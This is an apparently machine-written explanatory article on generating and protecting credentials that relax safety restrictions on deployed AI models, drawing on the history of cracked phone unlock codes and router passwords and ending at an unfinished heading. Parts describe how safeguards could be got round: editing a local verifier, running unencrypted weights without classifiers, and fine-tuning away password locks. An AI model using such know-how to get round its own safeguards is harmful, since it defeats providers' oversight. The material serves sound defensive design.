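# Credentials that lift safety restrictions on deployed AI models: how to generate, store and protect them

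## What an unlock credential is and what it must withstand

Companies that deploy AI models restrict what those models will do for the general public, and some companies relax the restrictions for users they have vetted. An unlock credential is whatever such a user, or the user's software, presents to get the relaxed version, such as a code, a token, a signed licence file or a logged-in account. The issuer is the party that grants the credential, and the verifier is the software or hardware that checks it. An outsider must not be able to work out the credential from a serial number, an account name or a copy of the deployed software.

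A security tester might ask GPT‑5.5 to write a working demonstration of an attack on a published flaw in React Server Components, a widely used piece of web software, to confirm that her company has fixed it. Judging by the sample answers in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the default service either flags her chat as a possible cybersecurity risk or declines and offers something milder, such as a scanner that checks version numbers. Once OpenAI has verified her for defensive work, the model answers the same request with a vulnerable test server, the attack code and a write-up. If she then asks it to try the attack on a live address, it declines. Only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a more permissive model that OpenAI offers to fewer users under stricter checks, will try the attack on a live address.

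Her credential was an entitlement, a permission that the provider records on its own servers against a verified account, so she never typed a code. Its scope was limited to lifting certain safeguards on one specific model.

Users can't show that they are legitimate by explaining themselves in the prompt, because anybody can type the same explanation. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A student might ask it for an exam, and someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system might ask it in the same words, as one innocent-looking step among several. Any backstory in the chat comes from the person whose honesty is in doubt. Wybitul proposes that the provider look up the user's authorisation in its own database instead. He did not test this, but the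 argument for needing evidence from outside the conversation seems hard to refute.

### Which safeguards a credential can lift

A safeguard is any measure that restricts what a deployed model will do, and there are three main kinds. Trained refusals are encoded in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the model declines in its own words. Classifiers are separate systems that read requests or answers and intervene when something looks dangerous. Monitoring lets the answer through but keeps a record, so the provider can notice misuse and act on it later.

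A trained refusal and a classifier block can look alike from the outside, but a developer can tell them apart. In Anthropic's programming guide *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's intervention arrives as a special "refusal" marker with a category attached, while the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. Classifiers can also redirect requests instead of blocking them. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes an earlier system in which classifiers sent suspicious traffic from GPT‑5.3‑Codex to GPT‑5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills.

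A credential that lifts one of these may leave the others in place, and which one it lifts can make a large difference. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test on advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with every safeguard on, and 2.0% under the Daybreak Blue access tier, which removes the screening around the model. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

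So the classifiers were barely an obstacle on these requests. The refusals came from the model's weights, which a server setting can't change. To lift them, OpenAI had to train another model and use the credential to control who may call it. (OpenAI built this test and filled it with hard cases, so the half-point gain is weak evidence of how much Daybreak Blue helps with everyday defensive work.) Anyone designing a credential should therefore specify which layer it lifts, such as the classifiers or the model's trained refusals, rather than just writing "safeguards off".

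Developers tend to keep monitoring in place, or tighten it, when they lift refusals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which relaxes safeguards for vetted security professionals, requires users to let the company retain their data, with an exception for some organisations. Every tier also prohibits certain activities, including extortion and mass destruction of data. OpenAI likewise tells approved customers that they do not get zero data retention by default and that some safeguards still apply.

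### Where the check runs

The first design choice is where to put the verifier. It can run on the provider's servers, on a machine the customer controls, or inside the model's weights. The choice matters because it determines what an attacker can inspect.

When the check runs on the provider's servers, an attacker sees only what he sends and what comes back. A blocked request to Anthropic returns a marker, a category such as "cyber" and a sentence of explanation. The attacker cannot read the checking program or the list of approved accounts. He can guess, but each guess is a request that the provider can count, slow down or cut off. The provider can also change the rule overnight without asking anyone to install anything.

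Nearly all of that is lost when the verifier runs on a customer's own machine. The owner can copy the verifier, inspect its code, and run it a billion times offline. He can eventually extract any secret stored in it, unless special hardware protects it. He can set the clock back so that an expired licence looks current, or restore yesterday's disk so that a single-use code works twice. He can also edit the verifier so that it accepts any input. If the weights are stored unencrypted, he can load them into other software that has no verifier or classifiers. Cryptography can stop him from forging a credential, but by itself it can't stop him from removing the verifier.

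The check can also be part of the model. In the simplest version, developers train the model to behave one way when a password appears in the prompt and another way when it doesn't. This leaves no line of code to edit, because the comparison is spread across the weights. But someone who has the weights can train them further. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel et al., 2026) cites earlier experiments in which training on a small number of demonstrations restored the locked abilities without the password.

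El Feghali and colleagues propose an alternative: a key that never appears in the prompt. It specifies how to rearrange about 5% of the model's parameters, and the restricted abilities work only in the rearranged model. In one test, the model recalled all 400 invented facts with the key and none without it. They report that this design resists extraction by fine-tuning. However, their models had 180 million and 650 million parameters, far fewer than commercial systems, and the locked abilities were harmless stand-ins such as Spanish.

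### The tools

Almost every scheme for unlock credentials uses a few standard pieces of cryptography, and many failures come from using one where another belonged.

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and for a good function nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string. The common hash function SHA‑256 turns "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 64 characters that begin d7a8fbb3. With a full stop after "dog", the result begins ef537f25. These strings look random, so people mistake them for secrets, but computing a hash requires no secret. If an unlock code is the hash of a serial number, anyone who knows how the code is made and can read the serial number can compute it.

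A keyed hash fixes this by mixing in a secret key. The usual construction is HMAC (hash-based message authentication code). With H for the hash function, m for the message, K for the key padded to the length of the hash's input block, ‖ for joining two strings and ⊕ for combining them bit by bit, it is:

HMAC(K, m) = H( (K ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m ) )

Here ipad and opad are two fixed, public constants. With the key "key", which is far too weak for real use, the sentence about the fox now gives a string that begins f7bc83f4, which nobody could have predicted without the key. The second hash is needed because, with SHA‑256 and the simpler recipe H(K ‖ m), someone who has seen one valid output can often compute another for a longer message without learning K.

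HMAC requires the verifier to hold the same key as the issuer. This is fine if the verifier runs on the provider's servers, but if it runs on a customer's machine, the customer could use the key to make new codes.

Digital signatures use two keys. The issuer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, which can't be used to sign. RSA, one of the older methods, can be shown with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the number 5, the issuer raises it to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14. To check the signature, the verifier raises 14 to the 3rd power, which gives 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5. If someone has changed the message to 6, the check fails because the remainder doesn't match the message.

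In practice, the signed number comes from the hash of a statement such as "this customer, this model, cyber classifier off, until 31 December", and 33 is replaced by a number of at least about 617 digits. Anyone can split 33 into 3 × 11 and use that to work out the 7, but nobody has publicly shown how to do this with the full-size number.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a secret is. A secret with n bits of entropy is one of 2ⁿ equally likely values. A random eight-digit code has 100 million possibilities, or about 27 bits. An attacker who can test a billion guesses a second on his own computer can try them all in a tenth of a second. Trying every 128-bit code would take him about 10²² years. But if he has to submit his guesses to a server that allows only five tries per account, his chance of guessing an eight-digit code is one in 20 million, so eight digits may be enough there.

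Hashing a code that has only 100 million possible values doesn't make it harder to guess. The 64-character output still has only about 27 bits of entropy. A code computed from a serial number without a secret key has no entropy for anyone who knows the serial number and the formula.

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote about military ciphers in 1883, held that a scheme must stay safe when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. OpenAI's programme gives a small example. To ask for fewer refusals through the programming interface, a customer sets a field in the request to "daybreak_red", a word that OpenAI prints on a public help page. Publishing the word doesn't weaken the scheme, because the request must also carry a secret key from a project that the customer has enabled for the purpose, inside an approved organisation. Many handset unlock codes instead relied on nobody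 finding out the formula.

### Who attacks

The weakest attacker is an outsider who has only a public identifier, a non-secret value that names a device, deployment or account. He may have read a serial number off a sticker or seen an account number in a screenshot. The identifier should give him no advantage over someone guessing without it. Anthropic handles one such case sensibly. An applicant who uses Claude through Amazon's cloud enters a 12-digit account number to identify the account, then has to prove control of it by creating a role inside it, which takes administrator rights.

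A customer who owns the hardware is much harder to defend against. He may want his licence to cover a bit more than he paid for, or to last another year. He has the verifier and unlimited time to work on it. Everything above about checks on customers' machines concerns him, and keeping the check on the provider's servers mostly removes the threat he poses.

Another possible attacker, perhaps a reseller or a company with a thousand licensed machines, holds many identifier-code pairs and looks for a pattern in them. This may well succeed against a home-made formula. If the codes are generated using HMAC with a strong key, even a million pairs should not help the attacker predict another code. But if the key is short, a single pair is enough, because the attacker can try every key until one reproduces the known code.

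An insider at the issuer can get valid credentials without breaking any security measure. An engineer may be able to read the master key (the secret from which the issuer derives many codes), or a support clerk may be able to approve an account as a favour. The only defences that help much are limits on what any one employee can do and records of what each one did.

Someone who steals a valid credential has the same advantage. Whether he found a key that a programmer left in a public code repository or tricked an approved user out of a password, the verifier accepts it because it is valid. The damage can be limited by giving the credential a narrow scope and a short life, and by tying it to something the thief didn't steal. Making the code longer doesn't help. OpenAI has required hardware security keys on individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September 2026. In its lowest tier, Anthropic accepts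 programming keys only if they expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it accepts none.

### Is there a master password?

No major AI developer is publicly known to use a single secret phrase that switches off the safeguards for whoever types it, though people sometimes imagine that each company has one. This finding rests on a narrow search of Anthropic's and OpenAI's public pages on refusals and access, and the search did not cover other developers. A company with such a phrase would also have good reason to keep quiet about it. However, OpenAI says its hard rules for model behaviour are "not overridable by users or developers", which suggests that it has no such phrase.

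The closest example found is a long test string that blocks responses instead of unlocking them. Anthropic published it in a guide in 2025 so that programmers could check how their software handles a refusal, though a later version of the guide omits it. Letting anyone use the string was harmless because it could only trigger refusals. A shared unlocking phrase would stop being secure as soon as one person leaked it. Because everyone would use the same phrase, the issuer couldn't tell who had leaked it, or revoke that person's access without revoking everyone else's.

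## How handset unlock codes and similar codes were worked out from public identifiers

Mobile operators often sell phones at a discount and earn the money back from customers' monthly payments. To keep customers from taking a discounted phone to another operator, operators use a SIM lock, software that restricts the phone to certain operators' SIM cards. Typing an unlock code into the phone removes the lock, usually permanently. For many models, anyone who could read the phone's identification number could also work out the code.

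*Digital cellular telecommunications system (Phase 2+); Personalisation of GSM Mobile Equipment (ME)* (1997), the standard for these locks from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, describes how the check works. The phone stores a list of permitted networks, the unlock code and an indicator of whether the lock is on. Whenever someone inserts a SIM card, the phone reads the subscriber number from the card, picks out the digits that identify the network and looks for them in its list. If they aren't there, the phone allows only emergency calls. If the user types the stored code, the phone sets the indicator to "off" and stops checking.

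So the phone that the customer takes home contains the verifier, the correct code and the lock that the verifier controls. ETSI anticipated many of the risks this creates. Its standard says that codes for network locks should have 8 to 16 digits, differ from phone to phone and be generated randomly or pseudo-randomly. It should be impractical to read them out of the phone, and the phone should block or slow down repeated guesses. The same clause warns that criminals might try to erase the lock by freezing or baking the phone. A much later release of the standard, 3GPP's *Personalisation of Mobile Equipment (ME)*, repeats these requirements almost word for word.

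But "pseudo-random" is a loose term. If a manufacturer makes the code by scrambling the phone's identification number, the code arguably qualifies, because it looks random and differs from phone to phone. The clause doesn't require the scrambling to use a secret key.

### What an IMEI contains

The identification number is the IMEI (International Mobile Equipment Identity), which has 15 digits. The first eight identify the model, the next six are the phone's serial number, and the last is a check digit. Phones made before 2003 used six digits for the model and two for the factory.

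The check digit catches typing mistakes. To calculate it for the 14 digits 49015420323751, we double every second digit, starting with the 9, and add up all the resulting digits, counting 18 as 1 + 8. The total is 52, so the check digit is 8, which brings the total to the next multiple of ten. Anyone can do this sum, so an attacker who knows the first 14 digits doesn't have to guess the last one.

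Nobody designed the IMEI to be secret. Manufacturers print it under the battery, on the SIM tray or on the back of the phone, and most phones display it when the user types a short, well-known sequence. The mobile network reads it too. A shop assistant, a repairer or a previous owner could easily have a copy.

The IMEI also varies less than its length suggests. Phones of one model share their first eight digits, and the check digit follows from the rest, so only the six serial digits vary. That gives a million possibilities, or about 20 bits of entropy, compared with about 50 bits for a random 15-digit unlock code. If the manufacturer computes the code from the IMEI, an attacker who knows the formula, the model and the operator has at most a million codes to consider, and can compute the exact code once he reads the phone's IMEI.

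### Free calculators for Nokia and Huawei codes

Deriving unlock codes from IMEIs is convenient because the manufacturer can recompute a code whenever an operator asks for it. A US application from December 1995, reproduced in Google Patents' *Methods and apparatus for locking communications devices*, already described this approach. In its design, all the phones in a production batch contain the same method for turning an IMEI into a handset key, which the system then condenses into a five-digit PIN for permanent unlocking. Each digit runs only from 0 to 7, so there are 32,768 possible PINs.

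The application states that breaking one phone must not compromise others. But in its main example every phone in the batch contains the shared method, so someone who took one phone apart could compute the PINs of the rest. (It also mentions the safer alternative of storing a separate key in each phone.) It is unclear whether any manufacturer sold phones that worked this way.

Nokia sold phones with unlock codes that depended on the IMEI and the operator. Popular Science's *Take the shackles off your cellphone* (2004) told readers that free software would calculate the code for a Nokia phone. The magazine's writer posted the serial number and operator of a Nokia 3595 on a forum and had two codes the next morning, the first of which worked. For other makes, a website would email a code for $10 to $20, and only a few difficult models needed a data cable.

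Nokia phones of that period stopped accepting codes after five wrong attempts. This limit protected well against guessing, since five guesses at a 15-digit code have a negligible chance of success, but not against a calculator that gave the right code the first time.

Huawei's mobile modems, which connect a laptop to the phone network, had the same weakness. Appuals' *How to Unlock Huawei Modem and Pocket WiFi Devices?* describes owners copying the IMEI from a settings page into an online calculator to get an unlock code. By December 2014, according to hovatek (2014), in *[Tutorial] How to Unlock Huawei Modems (v1, v2 and v3) Algo*, one free calculator covered three generations of Huawei's algorithm. Huawei therefore seems to have replaced its formula at least twice without fixing the problem, because once somebody had worked out the new formula, they could calculate the code for every modem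 that used it.

### How outsiders got the formulas

An owner can look for the formula inside the device. yifan.lu's *Unlocking T-Mobile 4G Hotspot (ZTE MF61)* (2012) describes one such search. The owner had about three million lines of machine-level code with no function names, for a processor he had never programmed. He spent a couple of hours learning its instruction set from the manuals, then searched the code for text he expected to find near the unlock check. This takes skill and patience, but one person can do it at home. Unlike guessing, it has to be done only once for each formula.

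Sometimes the formula is in a program that runs on an ordinary PC. In *WPA2 Key Generation Vulnerability*, Sanchez (2013) examined set-up assistants for Linksys and D-Link routers and found that they contained the method for generating default Wi-Fi passwords. A company that protects its firmware carefully can still reveal the formula in a helper program or in software it sends to repair shops.

Formulas also reached outsiders through leaks and theft, which are harder to document because the people involved rarely publish an account. One well-known case is COMP128, a set of confidential algorithms that SIM cards used to prove their identity to the network. A partial description of the first version leaked in 1997, researchers worked out the rest by reverse engineering, and the whole algorithm was public in 1998. Some unlocking services didn't need the formula, because they had contacts inside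 a manufacturer or operator who could look up codes.

Novella Lorente, Meijer and Verdult (2015) report in *Scrutinizing WPA2 Password Generating Algorithms in Wireless Routers* that the router maker Arcadyan published its password formula in a patent, which a forum post pointed out in 2011. They later tried the formula on similar routers from a large Dutch operator, and it produced 9 of the 12 digits correctly. Without opening the firmware, they had narrowed the password to at most 100,000 candidates.

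### Searching for the code: Nokia's SL3

With Nokia's later lock, SL3 (Sim Lock 3), calculators could no longer derive the code from the IMEI. According to mrb's blog post *104-GPU Cluster Built to Unlock Nokia Phones*, the phone stores a hash of the 15-digit code joined to a random number and the IMEI. Because the random number and IMEI differ between phones, an attacker can't compute one table of hashes and use it on all of them, but has to start a new search for each phone.

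But the code was still only 15 digits long. An attacker could connect the phone to a computer, copy out the hash and test guesses on his own hardware, where Nokia's limit on wrong attempts didn't apply. SHA‑1, the hash function in SL3, is quick to compute, and graphics processors (GPUs) can test huge numbers of guesses in parallel.

Unlocking businesses bought many graphics cards. mrb counted 52 in a photograph of a cluster that reportedly belonged to one unlocking team. He identified them from the position of their sockets as Radeon HD 5970s, which have two processors each, for a total of 104 GPUs. People with SL3 phones had to pay a service with a cluster like this until 23 December 2010, when a rival team released a program that let individuals run the search on their own high-end cards in "hours or days".

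Reported search times vary a good deal. Those below come from an anonymous blog post, microcelllab's *sl3 unloking with mx box* (2012), and threads on a password-cracking forum, including hashcat Forum (2012).

| Graphics hardware | Reported time per phone | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One GeForce GTX 690 | 10 days 10 hours for every code | hashcat Forum |
| One Radeon HD 6870 | 9 days 7 hours for every code | hashcat Forum |
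| One Radeon HD 7970 | 4 days 19 hours for every code | hashcat Forum |
| Four Radeon HD 6990s | under a day | hashcat Forum |
| One Radeon HD 5870 | about 43 hours on average | microcelllab |
| One Radeon HD 5970 | about 24 hours on average | microcelllab |
| Two Radeon HD 5970s | about 12 hours on average | microcelllab |

The GTX 690 figure is the easiest to check, because the program's output shows about 1.1 billion guesses a second against 10¹⁵ possible codes. The blog's average times look too short. Finding a random code should take, on average, about half the time needed to try every code. That would be 57 hours for the HD 7970, but the blog gives 43 hours for the older HD 5870. Even if the true times were twice as long as the blog's, 52 HD 5970s would need only about an hour per phone.

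One of the two obvious ways to make the search impractical was a longer code. *Improvements in Brute Force Attacks* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reproduces the abstract of a paper on GPU searches, according to which 128 bits is today's recommended minimum, though many real systems still use less. A code with 128 bits of entropy would need 39 decimal digits. ETSI's limit of 16 digits allows only about 53 bits, so no compliant code could have been long enough once the attacker had the hash.

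The other was a slower check. Early iPhones also used a 15-digit unlock code, but testing a guess involved several more expensive steps. One search program managed about 400,000 guesses a second on a four-core server, at which rate trying every code would take 79 years. (The comparison flatters the iPhone, because graphics cards would have been faster than that server.)

### One PIN for every ZTE base station

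The ZTE WF721, a base station that connects an ordinary landline telephone to the mobile network, had a different kind of lock. When an owner inserted a SIM card, the base station silently set a PIN on it, so the card wouldn't work in any other device unless the owner knew the PIN.

Halfacree reports in *Jason Gin Reverse Engineers the SIM Lock PIN From ZTE WF721* that a SIM card allows only three to five PIN attempts before it requires a second, longer code, and that too many mistakes with that code make the card permanently unusable. Guessing the PIN was therefore impractical, so Gin, an engineer, opened his base station and recorded the electrical signals between it and the card. The base station had to send the PIN every time it started up, and it did so without encryption.

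Other owners of the ZTE WF721 found that the four-digit PIN Gin published in *Recovering the SIM card PIN from the ZTE WF721 cellular home phone* (2019) also worked for them. Gin concluded in the comments that all WF721s use the same PIN, and called this probably the most useful result of the exercise. One reader's grandfather had locked two of their SIM cards by trying out a WF721, and the published PIN unlocked both.

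In the case described in Hackaday's *Unlocking SIM Cards with a Logic Analyzer* (2020), the SIM card resisted guessing as it should have. Security failed because the base station contained the PIN in readable form and ZTE used the same PIN everywhere. With a random PIN for each unit, Gin's soldering would have unlocked only his own card. The article's conclusion that physical access to a device "largely negates any security measures" is therefore a little too strong here.

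### The same fault in Wi-Fi routers

Many internet providers supply a router with a default Wi-Fi password printed on a sticker underneath. The password looks random, so many customers see no reason to change it. Novella Lorente and colleagues took apart routers from large Dutch providers to find out how these passwords were generated.

The researchers present five cases, one of which covers a large family of router models. Every password algorithm they recovered used the router's MAC address, its serial number or both. A MAC address identifies network hardware, and a router broadcasts its own to everyone in range. A single firmware image contained as many as eight password algorithms, all starting from the serial number.

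Two of the routers generated their default passwords by hashing their MAC addresses with a fixed constant. The constant was the same in every unit, and anyone who extracted the firmware could read it, though the designers perhaps thought of it as a secret key. For extracting the firmware, the researchers mention a $30 interface tool and a $6 debugger. If those failed, they could remove the memory chip and read it with equipment costing a few hundred dollars. Removing the chip will probably destroy the router, but the constant recovered from it can be used to work out the default passwords of all the others from their MAC addresses.

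Routers that derived the default password from the serial number were slightly harder to attack, because they didn't broadcast the serial number. But they broadcast a network name, and the default name was also derived from the serial number. An attacker could discard every serial number that didn't produce the visible name, which typically left several thousand candidates. The attacker could then record one device logging in to the network and test the candidates against the recording on their own computer. The whole attack took a few minutes.

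WPA2, these routers' security protocol, runs each password through 4,096 rounds of a keyed hash to slow down guessing. A similar slowdown would have stretched the ten-day SL3 search on one card to more than a century. It hardly protected the routers, because only a few thousand passwords were left to try.

Novella Lorente and colleagues roughly estimate, without a count, that millions of households were probably using such passwords. The industry had learned little from an earlier case. In 2008 a researcher had published the same weakness in another make of router, Dutch newspapers and broadcasters had covered it, and one provider had replaced most of the affected units. Seven years later, the successors still had the problem. *In Stickers We Trust*, a 2016 HITB conference talk, presented the algorithm for another widespread modem, rewritten in about 100 lines of code.

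The researchers' main recommendation was to delete the algorithm. The factory already writes a unique serial number and MAC address into each router and prints both on the sticker, so it could write and print a random password in the same step. This seems right, and it removes the usual excuse that giving each router its own random password is too much trouble.

### Random codes, and attacks that skip the code

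Samsung and Motorola switched to generating codes at random, programming them into the phones and keeping copies in a central database. A calculator can't work out these codes because no formula produces them. Motorola's codes were often only eight digits long. That is enough while the phone limits guesses and keeps the stored value hidden, but not once an attacker can copy a hash of the code.

A random code also protects only against unlocking by code entry. The phone's memory still holds an indicator of whether the lock is on, and unlockers learned to connect the phone by cable and rewrite it. Others exploited software bugs or replaced portions of the firmware. ETSI's standard had called for making the indicator impractical to alter without completely disabling the phone, but it left the method to manufacturers.

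Another approach left the phone's software unchanged. From 2004 a company in Prague sold the Turbo SIM, a tiny chip that sits between the SIM card and the phone and can change the data passing between them. Unlockers used such devices to give the phone a false network identity that matched an entry on its list, so the phone worked normally even though it was still locked.

Manufacturers had mixed motives. Strong locks pleased the operators who bought phones in bulk, but everyone else preferred phones that were easy to unlock. Persistent weaknesses are therefore not always evidence that the problem was technically hard.

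### Where the comparison with AI models holds

The comparison with locked phones holds when the attacker owns the device that checks the code, as when a company runs a vendor's model on its own machines. If the vendor computes each installation's unlock code from its serial number, one customer can extract the formula and produce codes for all the others. If the vendor stores a hash of a random code, the customer can test guesses against it offline, and a 15-digit code is too short to prevent this. If a setting on the machine switches the classifiers off, the customer may be able to change it without the code.

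A SIM lock depends on a single indicator, whereas an attacker who disables a model's classifiers by changing a setting must still get past the model's trained refusals.

When the verifier runs on the provider's server, most of the attacks in this history fail because the attacker has no chip to remove, no hash to copy and no indicator to rewrite. The exception is the oldest attack, the calculator, which produced a valid code on the first attempt from information that wasn't secret. A server would accept that code just as a Nokia phone did. If a provider computed codes from account names without a secret key, its security would depend on nobody learning the formula, which could still get out through a leak, a patent or a helper program. The provider could then cancel every code the same day, which Nokia could not do for phones it had already sold.

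## Deriving codes from identifiers with a secret key

Nokia and Huawei could safely have computed unlock codes from IMEIs if the calculation had also required a strong secret key that never left the company. In keyed derivation, the issuer computes each credential from a public identifier and a secret key. Each identifier produces a different code, which no one can predict without the key, so the issuer can print the identifier on the outside of the machine.

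### How the issuer makes a code

Suppose a vendor has installed a model at 2,000 customer sites. Each installation, or deployment, has a public identifier, such as D-0417. The customer at D-0417 has permission to run the model without its cyber classifier for the last three months of 2026. The vendor makes the code in four steps:

1. Once, before issuing anything, it generates a random 256-bit master key, K.
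2. It writes down the deployment (D-0417), the scope (cyber classifier off) and the period (2026-Q4) in a fixed format.
3. It puts K and that text through HMAC, the keyed hash: code = HMAC(K, deployment ‖ scope ‖ period).
4. It sends the customer the result, or the first 128 bits of it.

The vendor doesn't have to store the code, because it can recompute it whenever the customer loses it. In the simplest design, the verifier does the same calculation with its own identifier, the requested scope and today's date, then compares the result with the customer's code.

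An attacker who knows the formula, the identifier, the scope and the period still can't do step 3 without K. The fixed constant in the Dutch routers' formula was much like K, but every router contained a copy of it.

Keyed derivation doesn't stop copying. If a customer can change his machine's identifier to D-0417, the code for D-0417 will work there too. The verifier should read the identifier from something hard to change, such as a number fixed in a chip.

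### The standard forms

Designers don't need to invent the details. Krawczyk and Eronen (2010), in *HMAC-based Extract-and-Expand Key Derivation Function (HKDF)*, describe a method with two steps. The extract step turns uneven raw material into a proper key by computing HMAC(salt, raw material), where the salt is a random value that can be public. The expand step produces as much output as the application needs:

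T(1) = HMAC(PRK, info ‖ 1)

T(2) = HMAC(PRK, T(1) ‖ info ‖ 2)

PRK is the key from the extract step, and "info" describes what the output is for. An issuer whose master key is already 256 random bits can skip the extract step and use the master key as PRK. If "info" holds the deployment, scope and period, T(1) is computed like the vendor's code above, but with one extra byte in the input.

The document includes test values for checking software. Two of them use the same 22-byte secret, but the output begins 3cb25f25 with a particular salt and "info", and 8da4e775 when both are empty.

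HKDF can't make a weak master key strong, such as one picked from a list of likely passphrases, because its extract step concentrates entropy but doesn't add any.

The US standards body NIST has its own version. Chen (2022), in *Recommendation for Key Derivation Using Pseudorandom Functions*, gives this formula for what NIST calls counter mode:

K(i) = PRF(K_IN, [i] ‖ Label ‖ 0x00 ‖ Context ‖ [L])

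K_IN is the master key, and PRF is a pseudorandom function. HMAC is one of three approved choices for PRF. The counter i goes up by one for each block of output. Label gives the purpose, such as "unlock code", and Context names the parties, so the deployment, scope and period would go there. L is the length of the output in bits. Including L prevents a 128-bit code from being the first half of the 256-bit code for the same grant.

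HKDF and counter mode are both sound, but they give different codes from the same inputs, so the issuer and verifier have to agree on one. (In 2025 NIST proposed withdrawing FIPS 198-1, its old HMAC standard. Nobody had broken HMAC. NIST was moving the specification into a newer document and updating it for a newer family of hash functions.)

Both forms leave the layout of the text to the designer, and a careless layout can give two customers the same code for different permissions. Suppose the vendor numbers its deployments and scopes and joins the numbers without a separator. Deployment 12 with scope 3 gives "123", and so does deployment 1 with scope 23. Chen requires every combination of inputs to be encoded as a different string. The vendor can do this by using fixed-length fields or by writing each field's length in front of it.

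### Why a pile of valid codes doesn't reveal the key

A reseller who handled 1,999 of the vendor's 2,000 deployments might collect a code from each and try to predict the last one. He should fail if the vendor derives the codes with a pseudorandom function. A keyed function is pseudorandom if nobody without the key can practically tell its answers from those of an imaginary box that gives a fresh random number for each new question and the same number when a question is repeated.

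Suppose the reseller can predict the last n-bit code with probability p. Someone could use him to test whether a sealed machine contains HMAC or the random box by showing him 1,999 of the machine's answers and comparing his prediction with the next one. He would be right with probability p if the machine contains HMAC and 1/2ⁿ if it contains the random box, because earlier answers contain no information about a fresh random number. The gap, p − 1/2ⁿ, measures how well he tells them apart. If nobody can tell them apart, the gap must be negligible, so he does essentially no better than a blind guess.

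*New Proofs for NMAC and HMAC* (Bellare, 2006) proved that HMAC is a pseudorandom function if its compression function is one. The compression function is the part of a hash function that mixes one block of input at a time into a running result. An earlier proof also assumed that it is hard to find two inputs with the same hash. Bellare's proof does not need this assumption, which attacks on the older hash functions MD5 and SHA‑1 had undermined.

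The proof assumes that SHA‑256's compression function is pseudorandom, which nobody has proved. But it means that an attacker who could predict new codes from known ones would have found a serious flaw in one of the most closely studied hash functions.

The reseller could still find a short key by trying every possibility. According to Chen, a key of w bits takes at most 2ʷ tries, so a search at a billion tries a second would find a 40-bit key within about 18 minutes. In 2005, researchers broke a widely used car immobiliser that relied on a 40-bit key. The vendor's 256-bit key is far too long to find this way.

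### Why scope and period belong in the input

Including the scope in the calculation gives D-0417 a separate code for each classifier, which works only for that classifier. Without the scope, a customer with permission to switch off the cyber classifier could use the same code for the biology classifier, and the verifier could not reject it.

Leaving out the period would make every code permanent, and the vendor could cancel one only by changing the master key or the deployment's identifier. With quarterly periods, the code for 2026-Q4 stops working automatically on 1 January, if the machine's clock is right. Shorter periods limit the harm from a leak but require the vendor to issue more codes. For 2,000 deployments with one scope each, quarterly renewal takes 8,000 codes a year and weekly renewal takes 104,000.

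If a code leaks in October and the customer asks for a replacement within the same period, the vendor will compute the same code again, because the inputs haven't changed. Adding an issue number to the inputs solves this. The replacement is number 2, and the vendor tells the verifier to stop accepting number 1. A machine with no connection will keep accepting number 1 until someone brings it that message.

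Including these details also catches mistakes. If a clerk issues a code for the wrong site, the verifier there computes a different value and rejects the code. For similar reasons, Chen recommends tying a derived key to the parties that will use it, though this helps detect errors and doesn't necessarily make the key stronger. She also requires that a key used for derivation be used for nothing else, so the vendor shouldn't encrypt its backups with K.

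### What the verifier stores

These measures protect K from people who see codes, but not from people who take a verifier apart, and in the simplest design each verifier holds K. The vendor has four main ways to address this.

One option is to put the master key, K, in every machine. This is easy to build, and the verifier can check codes for any scope and period without an update. But an attacker who extracts K from one machine can make codes for all 2,000 machines, including codes for future periods.

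A safer choice is to give each machine its own key. The vendor computes D-0417's key as HMAC(K, "deployment key" ‖ D-0417), installs only that result, and generates the site's codes as HMAC(deployment key, scope ‖ period). An attacker who reads the deployment key can't work out K or D-0418's key, because an HMAC output doesn't reveal the key that produced it or make other outputs predictable. However, the machine's owner can still use the deployment key to grant himself every scope while that key is in use.

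The vendor can instead compute the valid codes in advance and store only their hashes on the machine. Three scopes and 36 monthly periods require 108 hashes, or about 3.5 kilobytes. The owner can't recover a code from its hash unless the code is short enough to guess offline, as happened with Nokia's SL3. If a customer needs a scope that the vendor didn't include, the vendor has to send an update.

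Finally, the machine can store nothing and send the code to the vendor's server for checking. This suits a model that also runs on the server. If the model runs on the customer's machine, the customer can still edit the program that acts on the server's answer.

The table counts a deployment as lost if the attacker can produce a code that its unmodified verifier accepts.

| What each machine stores | Lost if an attacker takes one machine apart | Lost if an attacker steals the issuer's master key |
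|---|---|---|
| The master key | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| A key for that deployment only | 1 | 2,000 |
| Hashes of that deployment's codes | 0, or 1 if the codes are short | 2,000 |
| Nothing, because the check is online | 0 | 2,000 |

The last column shows the drawback of deriving codes from K. A thief who has K can compute the same codes as the vendor, whatever the machines store. The vendor can recover fastest with online checking, because it can replace K on its own server that day. The other three designs require it to update 2,000 machines, some of which may have no connection.

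The vendor can reduce this risk with a hierarchy of keys, which Chen also describes. It might derive 20 regional keys from K, use each for 100 deployments and take K offline. Someone who steals one regional key can derive codes for only 100 deployments, while K still works for all 2,000. A hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without letting anyone read it out, makes K harder to steal.

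Special hardware can also help inside the customer's machine. According to NVIDIA, its Jetson computers, which often run AI models inside robots and cameras, can derive keys in NIST's counter mode from a secret in a hardware slot. Ordinary software receives the derived key without handling the original secret, so the loss of a derived key should affect only that machine.

The middle column leaves out owners who edit the verifier. None of the four options prevents this on customers' hardware, and one owner could pass the edited software to the other 1,999. A digital signature wouldn't stop him, although it would let the vendor check codes on that hardware without storing any secret there. Most offline schemes seem to need at least a separate key per deployment, and hashes of long codes are better where the vendor can plan the scopes ahead.

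### Volkswagen's worldwide keys

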